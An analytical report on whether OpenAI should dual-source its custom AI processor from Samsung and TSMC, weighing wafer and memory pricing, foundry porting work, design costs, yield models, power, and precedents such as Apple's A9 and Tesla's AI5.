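Broadcom deals with the foundry, so whether OpenAI gains from a cheaper wafer depends on its contract with Broadcom, which is not public. If Broadcom sells finished chips at a fixed price, it keeps the saving until the two companies negotiate again. If it charges its costs plus a percentage, OpenAI gets the saving but Broadcom has little reason to seek it. With a markup of 50 percent, for instance, every dollar off the wafer price would reduce Broadcom's profit by 50 cents. OpenAI would do best with a contract that passed on the cost of wafers and paid Broadcom a fixed fee.

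Broadcom has more leverage over TSMC than OpenAI does, because it buys wafers for many products. Its plan to have Samsung make some of its own chips could increase that leverage, even if Samsung never makes an OpenAI processor. OpenAI might also benefit, without paying for a second design.

OpenAI may be able to save more on Broadcom's own charges than on wafers. It could press for a lower price by finding another design partner, conceivably Samsung's chip-design division, which reportedly has that role in the Arm project. But OpenAI has had trouble financing its Broadcom chips. Broadcom is providing a financial backstop for Anthropic's order, and if OpenAI wanted similar help, it could not easily demand a discount too.

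### Bundling with memory

Unlike TSMC, Samsung can offer memory, processors and packaging together. *삼성전자, 브로드컴과 290조 규모 '반도체 동맹'···2나노·HBM 맞손* (고, 2026) describes Samsung's offer to Broadcom as a "one-stop turnkey" solution covering all three.

For OpenAI, the price of memory matters far more than the price of wafers. At $600 a stack, the memory for one chip costs $3,600, so a discount of less than 3 percent on memory would save as much as a 10 percent discount on the wafer. Memory prices have also risen much faster. Wccftech's *Samsung Is Unfazed by the DRAM Crash Hysteria* reports that Samsung raised its average DRAM price by 30 percent in the second quarter of 2026, after the price had doubled over the previous year. That average includes HBM, though HBM prices may have risen by less. If giving Samsung a processor to make could get OpenAI cheaper memory or a more certain supply of it,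 the order could be worthwhile even if Samsung's wafers were no cheaper than TSMC's.

But Samsung has most of the leverage in such a deal. It can sell its HBM to Nvidia or AMD at full price, so it would give OpenAI a discount only if it valued the foundry order more than the lost memory revenue. That seemed more likely a year ago, when the foundry had been losing money since 2022 and needed customers. By August 2026, the foundry was on course to fill its lines in the second half of the year, according to TrendForce's *From Pricing War to Pricing Power* (2026), and Lee Min-hee thought it could make a profit as early as 2027. Samsung still needs large customers for 2nm, though, and it might accept a lower price for the first well-known AI processor because that would help it attract others.

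A bundle would also make OpenAI more dependent on Samsung. Digital Citizen's *Samsung's 2nm, HBM4 and Packaging Portfolio* notes that customers with separate suppliers have more flexibility when they negotiate prices. If OpenAI bought everything from Samsung at one combined price, it would struggle to compare the price of each part with offers from TSMC or SK Hynix. Farrell and Klemperer's *Co-ordination and Lock-in* describes how suppliers win customers with low introductory prices and then profit once switching has become expensive. OpenAI could protect itself by agreeing on several years of prices in advance, or by keeping a version of the same chip in production at TSMC. The memory deal would not require dual sourcing, because Samsung could offer the same terms for a later processor that it made alone.

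## What it takes to fit one design to two foundries

If TSMC and Samsung both made the same processor, OpenAI would have to pay for two versions of it. The versions could share an architecture and run the same programs, but each would need its own layout, masks and tests. Tesla has the same problem with its AI5 chip. Elon Musk wrote that the two foundries would make slightly different versions because they "translate designs to physical form differently", in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Musk confirms Tesla AI5 and AI6 will be made at both Samsung*.

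### Why a finished layout belongs to one foundry

At tape-out, the customer gives the foundry a file that describes the shape of every transistor and wire on every layer of the chip. Those shapes follow one foundry's rules, such as how wide a wire must be and how close it may run to its neighbour. The rule manual for an advanced node can run to more than 1,000 pages, according to *The EDA Primer*, a SemiAnalysis guide to chip-design software (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026). A layout for TSMC would break many of Samsung's rules. Even if Samsung could print it, the chip might not work, because Samsung's transistors switch at different speeds and leak different amounts of current.

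Most of a chip's transistors are in standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do one simple job, such as combining two signals or storing one bit. All the cells in a row have the same height, so software can pack them together. The cell library for TSMC's N2 process contains tens of thousands of cells, including many versions of the same circuit that trade speed against power. Samsung's cells have different dimensions and connect to their wires at different points, so engineers can't replace TSMC's cells with Samsung's equivalents without changing other parts of the design. Wong and colleagues say that changing the library is the first step in moving a design to a new foundry and the one that causes the most rework.

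The transistors may also be of a different type. In a FinFET, current flows through thin upright fins of silicon. The gate, which turns the current on and off, covers three sides of each fin. In a gate-all-around transistor, current flows through a stack of flat sheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet. This gives the gate better control, so less current leaks when the transistor is off.

| | TSMC N3 | TSMC N2 | Samsung 2nm |
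|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor type | FinFET | Gate-all-around | Gate-all-around |
| How designers get a stronger transistor | More fins | Wider sheets | Wider sheets |
| Cell library | TSMC's N3 library | TSMC's N2 library | Samsung's own |
| Use by OpenAI | Jalapeño | Possible for a later chip | Possible for a later chip |

Semiconductor Engineering's *Making Chips At 3nm And Beyond*, written before either foundry had a 3nm process, predicted that the industry would change transistor types at that node. Samsung did so, but TSMC kept FinFETs for N3 and changed at N2. If OpenAI had a chip made on TSMC's N3 and Samsung's 2nm, the two versions would have different types of transistor. Pairing TSMC's N2 with Samsung's 2nm would avoid that, but the cells, wiring and design rules would still differ. Moving a chip from TSMC's N3 to its N2 would also require a new layout, so some of this work is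 normal whenever a company changes nodes.

### What carries over

Jalapeño's whole architecture can stay the same at either foundry, because its 64 slices of cores, their paths to memory and their number formats do not depend on who makes the transistors.

Most of the RTL code carries over too, and so does most of the verification, the work of checking that this code behaves correctly. This saves a lot of work, because Wong and colleagues say verification can take up to 70 percent of the effort in a chip project. Once engineers have a Samsung version, they can use software to prove mathematically that its network of cells does the same thing as the RTL, so they don't have to repeat all the original tests.

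The exception is code tuned to the speed of one process. Jalapeño runs at 1.7 gigahertz in OpenAI's laboratory, according to Tom's Hardware, so each step of a calculation has to finish in about 0.59 nanoseconds. OpenAI's models redesigned one of the chip's multipliers to finish in one clock cycle instead of two, 郑 reports. Suppose the same multiplier took 0.65 nanoseconds on Samsung's process. OpenAI could slow the whole chip to about 1.54 gigahertz or split the multiplication into two cycles again. Splitting it would change the RTL and require repeating some of the verification, and it could also change the timing that OpenAI's software relies on. OpenAI could avoid most of these problems by planning for both processes before writing the RTL, but the chip would then be somewhat slower than one designed for a single process.

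### From logic to layout

Engineers have to repeat every step that turns RTL into a layout. In synthesis, a program translates the RTL into a network of standard cells. Rerunning synthesis with Samsung's library takes mostly computer time, but the new network will be fast and slow in different places, and engineers have to fix the slow ones.

Each foundry has its own on-chip memory cell, the circuit that holds one bit, and supplies a program that builds blocks of memory from it. The chip-industry site SemiWiki describes an older project in which engineers moved a memory block from one foundry's 40nm process to another foundry's 28nm process and had to replace all the memory cells. The new cells left room for fewer wires on one layer. On another layer the wires came out in a different order, so the engineers had to correct the order by hand. The project took one person a month, half of it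 spent setting up the software, and each further block would have taken only a few hours.

That account promotes the company that sold the migration software, and the rules at 28nm were far simpler than those at 2nm. But it suggests that migrating memory blocks is not one of the slow steps. The larger difficulty is probably that Samsung's blocks would have different shapes, so engineers would have to rearrange the circuits around them.

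Engineers then draw a new floor plan, which sets where each part of the chip goes. Jalapeño's regular structure helps, since they can lay out one core slice and repeat it. Size is a bigger worry, because Jalapeño's main die is already close to the reticle limit. A later chip of the same size would exceed that limit if its circuits took up over about 2 percent more area on Samsung's process. OpenAI would then have to leave out some of the cores or split the die in two. The risk is greater if the TSMC version is on N2, because moving from TSMC's N3 to Samsung's 2nm would probably make the circuits smaller.

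The grid of wires that delivers power also has to change, because Samsung's wiring layers differ from TSMC's in thickness and resistance. A processor that uses several hundred watts at less than one volt draws hundreds of amperes, and at that current even a small resistance can leave some transistors with too little voltage. Finally, engineers check the timing of every path through the chip. They repeat the check for transistors that come out faster or slower than normal, at high and low voltage, and at different temperatures. Fixing a failure means moving cells or wires, which can cause new failures nearby, so this stage often takes many rounds.

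### The circuits that have to exist already

According to Wong and colleagues, a chip designer normally writes only 20 to 30 percent of a modern chip's RTL and licenses or reuses the rest. Many licensed blocks are ordinary digital logic and are as easy to move between foundries as OpenAI's own code. The HBM interface and the high-speed links to other chips are much harder to move.

These circuits are partly analog, meaning they work with continuously varying voltages as well as ones and zeros. Jalapeño exchanges data with the rest of its rack at 600 gigabytes a second, over links that must each send 200 gigabits a second without errors. That is 24 links if the 600-gigabyte figure counts one direction. Whether such a circuit works depends on small details of the transistors, so engineers adjust much of it by hand and then test it on a real chip. Suppliers advertise circuit blocks that have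 passed this test as "silicon-proven". Cadence, which sells chip-design software and licensed circuits, offers such blocks for TSMC's N2P process. OpenAI would need equivalents for Samsung's 2nm process.

Broadcom is known for its high-speed links, which customers can use when Broadcom handles the rest of the design. Broadcom plans to make some of its own 2nm products at Samsung and may adapt the links to Samsung's process for them. But the communications chips that Samsung named in July are unlikely to use HBM, so Broadcom could make them without developing an HBM interface for that process. Neither company has said publicly whether Broadcom has an HBM interface for Samsung's 2nm process.

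If the interface does not exist, engineers have to design it, put it on a small test chip and wait 8 to 12 weeks for the foundry to make the chip. Then they test it and perhaps try again. A year is a reasonable guess for this, which would make the licensed circuits the slowest part of the design work.

Better software has made analog circuits easier to move, but the published examples are of moves between processes at the same foundry. Cadence (2023) reported that its tool moved a design between TSMC's processes in as little as a third of the time manual work took. Synopsys' *Showcasing AI-Driven Analog Design Migration at Samsung SAFE Forum* describes using an AI-based tool to move a circuit from Samsung's 14nm process to its 5nm process. That circuit supplied a steady reference voltage, a much simpler job than exchanging data with HBM. Both companies were advertising their own products,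 but another Synopsys article, *Accelerating Analog Design Migration*, warns that analog circuits can delay an entire design.

A Samsung version could avoid part of the problem by keeping TSMC's companion die, which holds the fast external links, and changing only the main die. The main die would still need the HBM interface and a connection to the companion die, but not the external links. Samsung's version would then depend on TSMC for a part, but the companion die is small, so OpenAI could store enough of them to keep Samsung's line running for months if TSMC stopped.

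### From masks to working racks

A foundry prints each layer of a chip through a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* says an advanced chip needs more than 60 printed layers, each with its own mask. Samsung could not use any of TSMC's masks. Wong and colleagues say that a full set at an advanced node costs tens of millions of dollars and that the first version of a chip rarely goes into production. Jalapeño has already needed a second version, B0, and a revision of that size usually requires a complete new set. OpenAI should therefore expect to buy at least two sets for a Samsung version.

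If Samsung also did the packaging, engineers would have to redesign the layer that connects the processor to its memory. They would then test whether the new package bends or cracks as it heats up.

Engineers then test the first chips, checking each function and running samples at high temperature for days or weeks to find out how quickly they wear out. Results for TSMC's version would not prove that Samsung's lasts, because wear depends on the materials and the process. In August, nine months after tape-out, OpenAI said it was still qualifying Jalapeño for production. This stage had by then taken as long as the work from first RTL to tape-out.

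The software needs less work. If both versions carry out the same instructions in the same number of clock cycles, the same programs run on both. A difference in clock speed would mainly affect how OpenAI divides work among racks, and OpenAI could avoid mixing the two versions in one rack. Its own models can also help with the software. OpenAI reported that, for selected parts of one open model, AI-written programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast on Jalapeño as those its experts had written.

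Suppose the layout takes six months once the RTL is ready, and getting from tape-out to the first racks takes thirteen, as OpenAI planned for Jalapeño. A Samsung version would be ready after about nineteen months, or two and a half years if it first had to wait a year for licensed circuits. More engineers could shorten the layout but could do little to shorten the thirteen months after tape-out. OpenAI could have both versions ready together by starting both layouts at the same time, but it would need two teams of engineers.

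### The cost of a second version

Published estimates of chip design costs usually come from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS). They are rough and cover complete new chips. ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes* reports IBS's estimates of the maximum cost as $590 million for a 3nm chip and $416 million for a 5nm chip. An earlier IBS estimate for 3nm was $650 million. IBS later estimated $725 million for a fairly large 2nm chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*.

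A second physical version should cost much less. Software accounts for $314 million of the $725 million and verification for $154 million, and OpenAI would not have to pay for most of that work again. The remaining $257 million includes the architecture, which carries over, and the physical design, which would have to be redone.

In the low estimate below, OpenAI repeats half of the remaining $257 million of work and none of the verification for the second version, and buys one set of masks for $20 million. In the high estimate, it repeats all $257 million of that work and half of the verification, and buys two sets of masks at $30 million each.

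| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Physical design, licences and other costs | $130 million | $257 million |
| Repeated verification | None | $77 million |
| Masks | $20 million | $60 million |
| Total, rounded | $150 million | $400 million |

The shares are assumptions. The high estimate may count some masks twice, since the $257 million probably includes a first set. But a chip as large as Jalapeño could also cost more than the one IBS assumed. On these numbers, a second version would cost between a fifth and just over half as much as a new 2nm chip.

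### How many chips would pay for it

The number of chips that OpenAI would need to recover this cost is:

break-even number = extra one-off cost ÷ net benefit per chip

If a cheaper wafer is the only benefit, the saving depends on which TSMC process Samsung competes with. With 42 usable dies per wafer, Samsung's reported price of $20,000 would save about $240 per chip against the rumoured $30,000 for a TSMC 2nm wafer, and about $70 against a 3nm wafer at $23,000. IBS also forecast $30,000 for a 2nm wafer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*.

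The last column of the table shows how much computing capacity OpenAI would have to install in that generation if Samsung made 30 percent of the chips. One gigawatt is about 800,000 chips.

| One-off cost | Saving per Samsung chip | Samsung chips to break even | Samsung chips, in gigawatts | Whole generation, in gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | $240 | 630,000 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| $400 million | $240 | 1.7 million | 2.1 | 6.9 |
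| $150 million | $70 | 2.1 million | 2.7 | 8.9 |
| $400 million | $70 | 5.7 million | 7.1 | 24 |

OpenAI would have to pay for a second version of each chip generation it dual-sourced. If it divided its 10 gigawatts evenly among three generations, each would be about 3.3 gigawatts. Only the first row is below that, and it combines the lowest cost with the largest saving. That row also depends on Samsung getting as many usable dies from a wafer as TSMC does. If Samsung got 28 from a $20,000 wafer while TSMC got 42 from a $30,000 wafer, the cost per usable die would be the same.

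If the threat of moving orders also got OpenAI a 10 percent discount on TSMC's 2nm wafers, OpenAI would save about $70 on each chip TSMC still made. The generation would then break even at 1.5 gigawatts at the low cost and 4.1 gigawatts at the high one. But TSMC has little reason to give such a discount while its factories are full.

The calculation is very different if TSMC cannot supply enough chips, because every chip from Samsung is then one that OpenAI would not otherwise have had. If each were worth $2,000 more to OpenAI than it cost, 75,000 to 200,000 of them would pay for the second version. That margin seems modest for a component that costs about $5,000 to make. The chips would need at most a quarter of a gigawatt of power, less than OpenAI was discussing for a single data centre in December. OpenAI would also need enough memory and electricity for the extra chips.

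A second version's value as insurance depends on how likely a long stoppage at TSMC is. If Samsung was making 30 percent of OpenAI's chips when TSMC stopped for a year, it would supply about 800,000 chips during the stoppage. If each chip was worth $5,000 more than it cost, the total gain would be $4 billion. Insurance alone would then justify a second version only if the chance of such a stoppage during one chip generation was at least 4 to 10 percent. This is high for something that has never happened to TSMC. In a crisis, however, AI chips might be worth several times as much, and a chance of 1 or 2 percent could be enough.

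### What AI-assisted design changes

OpenAI has used its own models to design chips since early 2025, and the same methods could make a second version cheaper. In *‘This is how AI should be used’*, Roach (2026) credits OpenAI with halving the usual development time. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, told an industry forum that the team runs hundreds of AI agents overnight, according to Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, a commentary written partly with AI. The agents work on verification, timing and chip area. They read the logs to find out what went wrong, adjust the design software's settings and try again. Ho said this produced better designs in less time and for less money.

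A second foundry would require much of this work. Fixing the timing of a Samsung layout means running the same tools repeatedly with small changes, which agents can do without waiting for an engineer.

The models have also become more useful since Jalapeño. OpenAI published a report on their circuit designs in November, and 郑 summarizes it. The models suggested changes that reduced the cell area of Jalapeño's vector unit, which handles lists of numbers, by about 13 percent. OpenAI says tests on the finished chip confirmed the improvements. In joint work with AMD, the models improved some blocks of AMD's flagship graphics processor by up to 14 percent on a combined measure of power, performance and area. OpenAI says this much progress normally takes about a year but took less than five months, and AMD has already put some of the changes into chips it recently sent to a foundry.

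Those changes were to the RTL, so a second version could reuse them, though the gains might be smaller with another foundry's cells. They also show that AI can improve a design that good engineers have already worked on for years. But neither project involved moving a chip to another foundry, and OpenAI has not said how much of Jalapeño's speed came from AI. In June, OpenAI also credited Broadcom's expertise and close cooperation between its hardware and software teams, and said its models had sped up "parts of" the work. Shan and colleagues took the schedule as proof that AI speeds up chip design, but added that OpenAI had also spent heavily, made pragmatic choices and hired a very good team.

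AI can do little to reduce the cost or time of the steps after tape-out. The masks cost the same, wafers still take months to make, and testing how chips wear out still takes time. Someone also has to make a new HBM interface to prove that it works. Foundries share their design kits only under confidentiality agreements, so OpenAI and Broadcom would presumably have to keep Samsung's files separate from TSMC's. That may prevent them from using one AI model on both versions at once.

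If AI halved every cost except the masks, the second version would cost about $85 million to $230 million instead of $150 million to $400 million. This assumption is generous, because the total includes licence fees. With a saving of $240 per chip, OpenAI would then need 0.4 to 1.2 gigawatts of Samsung chips to break even. If AI also halved the six months of layout, the schedule would shorten only from nineteen months to sixteen.

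### The case for one foundry per chip

A second version that arrives late loses much of its value, because OpenAI plans new generations about a year apart. If the same engineers finish TSMC's version and then spend six months on Samsung's, half of that generation's year is over by the time Samsung's chips reach data centres. If the generation is 3.3 gigawatts and Samsung was to make 30 percent of it, Samsung would supply about 0.5 gigawatts instead of 1. That is below the break-even point even with the lowest cost and the largest saving in the table. If the licensed circuits took another year, OpenAI's next chip would be in service before Samsung's version of the old one.

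If OpenAI kept ordering the older chip, it would get less work out of scarce electricity. Shan and colleagues estimate that a rack of Nvidia's Rubin chips does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as a rack of the earlier GB200 systems. OpenAI's own chips may improve less between generations, but even a 50 percent gain would make it hard to justify filling a new data centre with the older one.

The engineers matter as much as the money. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* notes that people who can design chips at 2nm are scarce, and Wong and colleagues describe a growing shortage of chip engineers in general. A team that spends six months refitting a finished chip for another foundry could instead be working on the next one. Even if AI makes each engineer more productive, OpenAI would still have to choose between the two, because its engineers would also get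 more done on new chips. It might well gain more from a better third-generation chip than from a second version of its second-generation chip.

If OpenAI had TSMC make its second-generation chip and Samsung its third, it would pay for only one layout per generation and still learn how well Samsung's process works. It would also need the licensed circuits for Samsung's node, but it could develop them while TSMC's chip was in production, without delaying an older design.

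Unlike this plan, dual sourcing would let OpenAI move orders for its newest chip between the foundries when prices, yields or deliveries changed. If either foundry stopped production, the other could keep making OpenAI's best design. With one foundry per chip, a failure at Samsung could leave OpenAI with only the older generation, and a delay in Samsung's first OpenAI chip would hold up the whole third generation. OpenAI could protect itself against that delay by also preparing a TSMC version of the third chip and paying for its masks only if Samsung fell behind.

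## Whether Samsung's version would be good enough

A Samsung version of OpenAI's chip would be worth its extra cost only if Samsung could make enough working chips and they did nearly as much work per watt as TSMC's. Most of the public evidence on both points comes from phone chips, which are much easier to make than an AI processor the size of Jalapeño.

### How defects turn into cost

The simplest model of yield assumes that defects land on the wafer at random and that a single one ruins a die:

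Y = e^(−AD)

Y is the share of dies that work, A is the area of a die in square centimetres, and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. AD is the average number of defects on a die, and the formula gives the chance that a die has none. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a phone chip of 1 square centimetre yields about 90 percent, and an AI processor at the reticle limit of 8.58 square centimetres yields about 42 percent. If D doubles, the phone chip's yield falls only to 82 percent, but the AI processor's falls to 18 percent.

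Spare circuits can rescue many of the flawed dies. Suppose that 70 percent of the processor's area consists of 64 identical slices, as many as Jalapeño has, and that OpenAI can use a chip with up to two of them switched off. A defect in the other 30 percent of the area still ruins the die, so the yield becomes:

Y = e^(−0.3AD) × (chance that no more than two slices are faulty)

At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the first factor is 77 percent and the second is 98 percent, so the yield is 76 percent instead of 42 percent. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the yield is 53 percent instead of 18 percent. OpenAI has not published how much of its chip it can switch off, so the 70 percent and the two slices are assumptions.

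Nvidia sold imperfect copies of a large chip that Samsung made for it from 2020 on an older 8nm process. The chip, the GA102 graphics processor, measured 628 square millimetres and had 84 groups of cores. Nvidia sold those with 82 working groups as the RTX 3090 and those with 68 as the cheaper RTX 3080. OpenAI could likewise use its less perfect chips for smaller models.

The table shows what these yields would mean for costs, using the reported prices for 2nm wafers and assuming that Samsung has twice as many defects as TSMC. The defect figures are illustrative, not measured.

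| | Yield at 0.1 defects | Yield at 0.2 defects | Cost per usable die at TSMC ($30,000 wafer, 0.1 defects) | Cost per usable die at Samsung ($20,000 wafer, 0.2 defects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip, 1 cm² | 90 percent | 82 percent | $52 | $38 |
| AI processor, 8.58 cm², no spares | 42 percent | 18 percent | $1,180 | $1,850 |
| AI processor with two spare slices | 76 percent | 53 percent | $660 | $630 |

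Under these assumptions, Samsung would be cheaper than TSMC for a phone chip but much more expensive for a large processor without spare slices. With spare slices, the large processor would cost almost the same from either foundry. To match TSMC's cost per working die, Samsung needs only two thirds of TSMC's yield if the TSMC wafer costs $30,000, but 87 percent of it if OpenAI's alternative is a TSMC 3nm wafer at about $23,000.

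OpenAI could ask Samsung to charge for each working die instead of each wafer. Samsung would then pay for its own defects, but OpenAI would still receive fewer chips from the same number of wafers.

### What the reported yields mean

The latest reported yield for Samsung's 2nm process is nearly 60 percent. 鲍's *三星电子2纳米良率接近60%，剑指台积电力争科技巨头订单* attributes the figure to a report by the Korean outlet ChosunBiz on 28 September 2026, which cited industry sources. The figure is for SF2, the first version of the process, which was first used in mass production for Samsung's own phone processor, the Exynos 2600. The sources said the yield was about 30 percent in mid-2025, had reached the fifties by January and was about 55 percent in August.

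Other reports do not fit this steady rise. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Hits 55–60% 2nm Yields* (2025) cited a Korean newspaper's report that the yield had already reached that range in November 2025. Five months later it was still near 55 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*, which cautions that all such numbers are estimates, not disclosures by Samsung. Either the November report was too optimistic or Samsung made little progress over the winter. The investment firm KeyBanc put the yield below 40 percent, an estimate that Wccftech found hard to believe.

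The sources may be measuring yield at different stages of production. PhoneArena reported that only about 40 percent of Samsung's 2nm chips might be fit to sell after further losses in sorting and packaging. That figure could apply to the same wafer on which 55 percent of chips passed the first test.

PhoneArena put the yield of TSMC's 2nm process at 60 to 70 percent. TSMC does not publish a yield for N3, the generation Jalapeño uses. But it has made N3 chips in volume since late 2022, and defects usually become rarer as a process matures, so N3 is probably the safest of the three processes for a very large die.

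Samsung's figure does not apply directly to an OpenAI processor. When the estimate was 50 percent, TrendForce (2025) noted that it was a benchmark for phone processors and that real yields varied with die size. Assuming the Exynos 2600 measures 1 square centimetre, a yield of 60 percent implies about 0.5 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, the 8.58-square-centimetre processor would yield about 1 percent without spares and 11 percent with two spare slices. A foundry that got 70 percent on the same phone chip, ten points more, would get 5 percent and 26 percent on the large processor, more than double Samsung's yield in each case.

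These results are too pessimistic for both foundries, partly because real defects tend to cluster. Ten defects on one die ruin only that die, whereas ten scattered defects can ruin ten. A common formula that allows for clustering is:

Y = (1 + AD/α)^(−α)

A smaller α means defects are more clustered. With α equal to 2, a foundry that gets a 60 percent yield on the phone chip would get about 8 percent on the large processor without spares, instead of 1 percent. Some defect-free phone chips also fail because they are too slow or use too much power, and Jalapeño runs at a much lower clock speed than a phone processor. If the Exynos 2600 is larger than 1 square centimetre, Samsung's defect density is lower than this calculation assumes.

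Samsung's yield around the beginning of 2028, when OpenAI's second-generation chip could enter service, would matter more to OpenAI than its yield today. On the same assumptions, the rise in yield from 30 to 60 percent means that defects per square centimetre fell by more than half in about fifteen months. Another fall of that size would bring them to about 0.2 by the end of 2027, and the yield of the processor with spare slices would be about 50 percent. If defects fell only at the slower pace since January 2026, that yield would be about a third. Samsung would roughly match TSMC's cost per die in the table only in the first case.

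Even a poor yield might be acceptable if OpenAI could not get more wafers from TSMC, whose 2nm capacity is booked until 2028, according to industry sources cited by 鲍. With a yield of 25 percent, a Samsung wafer would give 15 usable processors at about $1,330 each. That is $670 more than a TSMC die in the table, but small compared with the roughly $5,000 cost of a finished component. The larger problem would be quantity, since 1,000 wafers a month would give 15,000 processors instead of about 45,000.

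### Power

A Samsung chip that works could still use too much electricity. 鲍 reports that in some tests outside Korea, the Exynos 2600 used more power than Qualcomm's latest phone chip for the same tasks. Some observers blamed Samsung's manufacturing process, but the two chips also have different designs, and the tests cannot separate the effect of the process from that of the design.

Suppose Samsung's version of OpenAI's chip drew 770 watts to do the same work that TSMC's version did with 700. Including each chip's share of the rack's other equipment, the power needed per chip would rise from 1.25 to 1.32 kilowatts, so a gigawatt would run about 42,000 fewer chips. At 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost about $170 per chip over four years, which is most of the $240 that Samsung's cheaper wafer could save at equal yields.

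Samsung's engineers are now working on power and heat. SF2P, the second version of the process, is supposed to use 25 percent less power than SF2 or run 12 percent faster, and to make a chip 8 percent smaller. Samsung began mass production of phone chips on SF2P in 2026, according to *TSMC, 1.4나노 개발 공개·삼성은 2나노 고도화⋯AI칩 수주 경쟁* (권, 2026). A third version, SF2P+, is due in 2027 or 2028.

TSMC plans to start volume production of its 1.4nm process in 2028 and expects it to use 25 to 30 percent less power than its 2nm process at the same speed. Samsung's 1.4nm process is not due until 2029. If OpenAI wanted TSMC's newest process for its third-generation chip, Samsung might have to make its version on a 2nm process.

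### Customers who left and customers who came

Samsung's record with earlier processes gives OpenAI a reason to be cautious. Like Nvidia and Qualcomm, Google left Samsung for TSMC when it moved production of its Pixel phone processor, the Tensor G5. PhoneArena's *Samsung Foundry is on the ropes* attributed the move to yields of around 30 percent at both 3nm and 2nm. AMD was also reportedly abandoning plans to use a Samsung 4nm process, according to Electronics360.

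Low yields have affected even Samsung's own products. Tom's Hardware reports that only a quarter to a third of Galaxy S26 phones use the Exynos 2600, because Samsung cannot make enough of the chips. If Samsung's foundry struggles to supply its own company with a phone chip, relying on it for a much larger OpenAI processor is a considerable risk.

More companies have nevertheless begun to use Samsung's 2nm process or to consider it:

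| Company | Product | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Exynos phone processors | In production |
| Tesla | AI5 and AI6 | Volume production due in 2027 |
| Preferred Networks, Japan | AI accelerators, with 2.5D packaging | Samsung has confirmed the order |
| MicroBT and Canaan, China | Cryptocurrency mining chips | Orders reported |
| Qualcomm | Phone processors | In talks in September 2026 |
| Amazon and Google | Not disclosed | Reportedly considering Samsung in December 2026 |

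The order from Preferred Networks resembles OpenAI's case most closely, because Samsung is to both make and package the AI processor. The mining chips, which Wccftech took as a sign of progress, are weaker evidence because miners use large numbers of small, simple chips that are far easier to make with a high yield.

*Samsung, Qualcomm deepen 2nm talks as pricing and yield hurdles persist* (Wang, 2026) reports that the two companies had not settled price, yield or the tuning of the process. *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* (Lee, 2026) reports that Amazon and Google are also interested in Samsung because of the shortage at TSMC. If Google returned, that would be strong evidence that Samsung had improved, since Google has already left once.

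Samsung's managers are more confident. *Samsung foundry to double 2nm design wins in 2026 on Broadcom talks* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July they expected the foundry to win more than twice as many 2nm projects in 2026 as in 2025. Kang Suk-chae, an executive vice president of the foundry, repeated the forecast in October, according to 권, and said the new projects included some from large cloud companies and AI customers. But the number of projects does not show how many wafers the customers will buy, because a small trial counts as much as a large order. Kang named no cloud company, and the AI customers could include OpenAI or many others.

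### Apple's A9

Apple had both Samsung and TSMC make the A9, the processor in the 2015 iPhone 6s. Samsung used a 14nm process and TSMC used a 16nm process. The analysis firm Chipworks measured Samsung's die at 96 square millimetres and TSMC's at 104.5. That difference of about 9 percent did not matter in a phone, but it would push a processor as large as Jalapeño past the reticle limit.

Owners soon found a difference in battery life. In early benchmark tests that kept the processor busy until the battery ran out, phones with TSMC's chip lasted nearly eight hours and phones with Samsung's about six. Apple replied that such tests did not represent ordinary use, and that its own tests and customer data showed a difference of only 2 to 3 percent.

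Apple and the testers could both be right, because a phone's processor is idle most of the time, and the screen and radio use much of the battery. But OpenAI would keep its processors busy as much of the day as possible, so the tests Apple dismissed are closer to its situation. A phone that lasts six hours instead of eight uses power a third faster. The testers had only a few phones, and chips from the same foundry also vary, so a third probably overstates the difference between the two processes. OpenAI would still have to measure both versions under a continuous heavy load.

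The A9 shows that two foundries can supply one complex chip in very large numbers, though Apple had TSMC alone make its next iPhone processor, the A10. Both versions of the A9 also used FinFETs, so it doesn't show whether a chip can be made with two different transistor types, as pairing TSMC's N3 with Samsung's 2nm would require.

### Tesla's AI5 and AI6

Tesla is attempting that combination with the AI5, a processor for its cars and humanoid robots. TSMC will use N3E and Samsung its 2nm process, according to a report by the Korean outlet The Bell, cited by TrendForce (2025). According to Tom's Hardware, Elon Musk said that volume was a main reason for using both companies and that Tesla could put surplus chips in its data centres. He denied that Tesla was using the AI5 to try out Samsung's Texas factory before giving it the next chip. Electrek's *Samsung's Texas fab enters production for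 Tesla's AI5 chip on 2nm* (2026) reports that Tesla wants several hundred thousand finished AI5 boards before it switches car production to the new chip.

Musk wrote in November 2025 that the two versions would differ physically but "the goal is that our AI software works identically", as Tom's Hardware reports. Neither version had reached tape-out at the time. Tesla has not published measurements comparing the two.

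In April 2026, Musk announced that Tesla had sent the design to both foundries. Samsung then adapted it to its own process. *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026) reports that in July a Samsung engineer wrote in a since-deleted LinkedIn post that the Samsung version had reached tape-out for 2nm production in Taylor, Texas. A tape-out comes before production, so it cannot show what the yield will be, though Nam took the news as support for the belief that Samsung's 2nm yield had passed 60 percent.

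Neither version is in volume production yet. *테슬라, AI5 칩 내년 중반 양산⋯삼성 파운드리 반등 기대감* (황, 2026) reported that on Tesla's second-quarter earnings call, Musk expected it to start around mid-2027, at Samsung in Texas and TSMC in Arizona. In November, *Tesla's AI5 Chip Goes to TSMC Affiliate GUC* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Taiwanese newspaper report that GUC, a design company affiliated with TSMC, was handling TSMC's version. GUC was expected to give its limited 3nm capacity to cloud companies first, which could delay the chip's large-scale use in cars until 2028. The article also said TSMC's version had reached tape-out a quarter before Samsung's.

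If these reports are right, the AI5 supports the argument from volume. Samsung started about three months later, but its version could still supply chips that TSMC lacks the capacity to make. That delay is also shorter than the six months OpenAI might lose if one team laid out the two versions one after the other.

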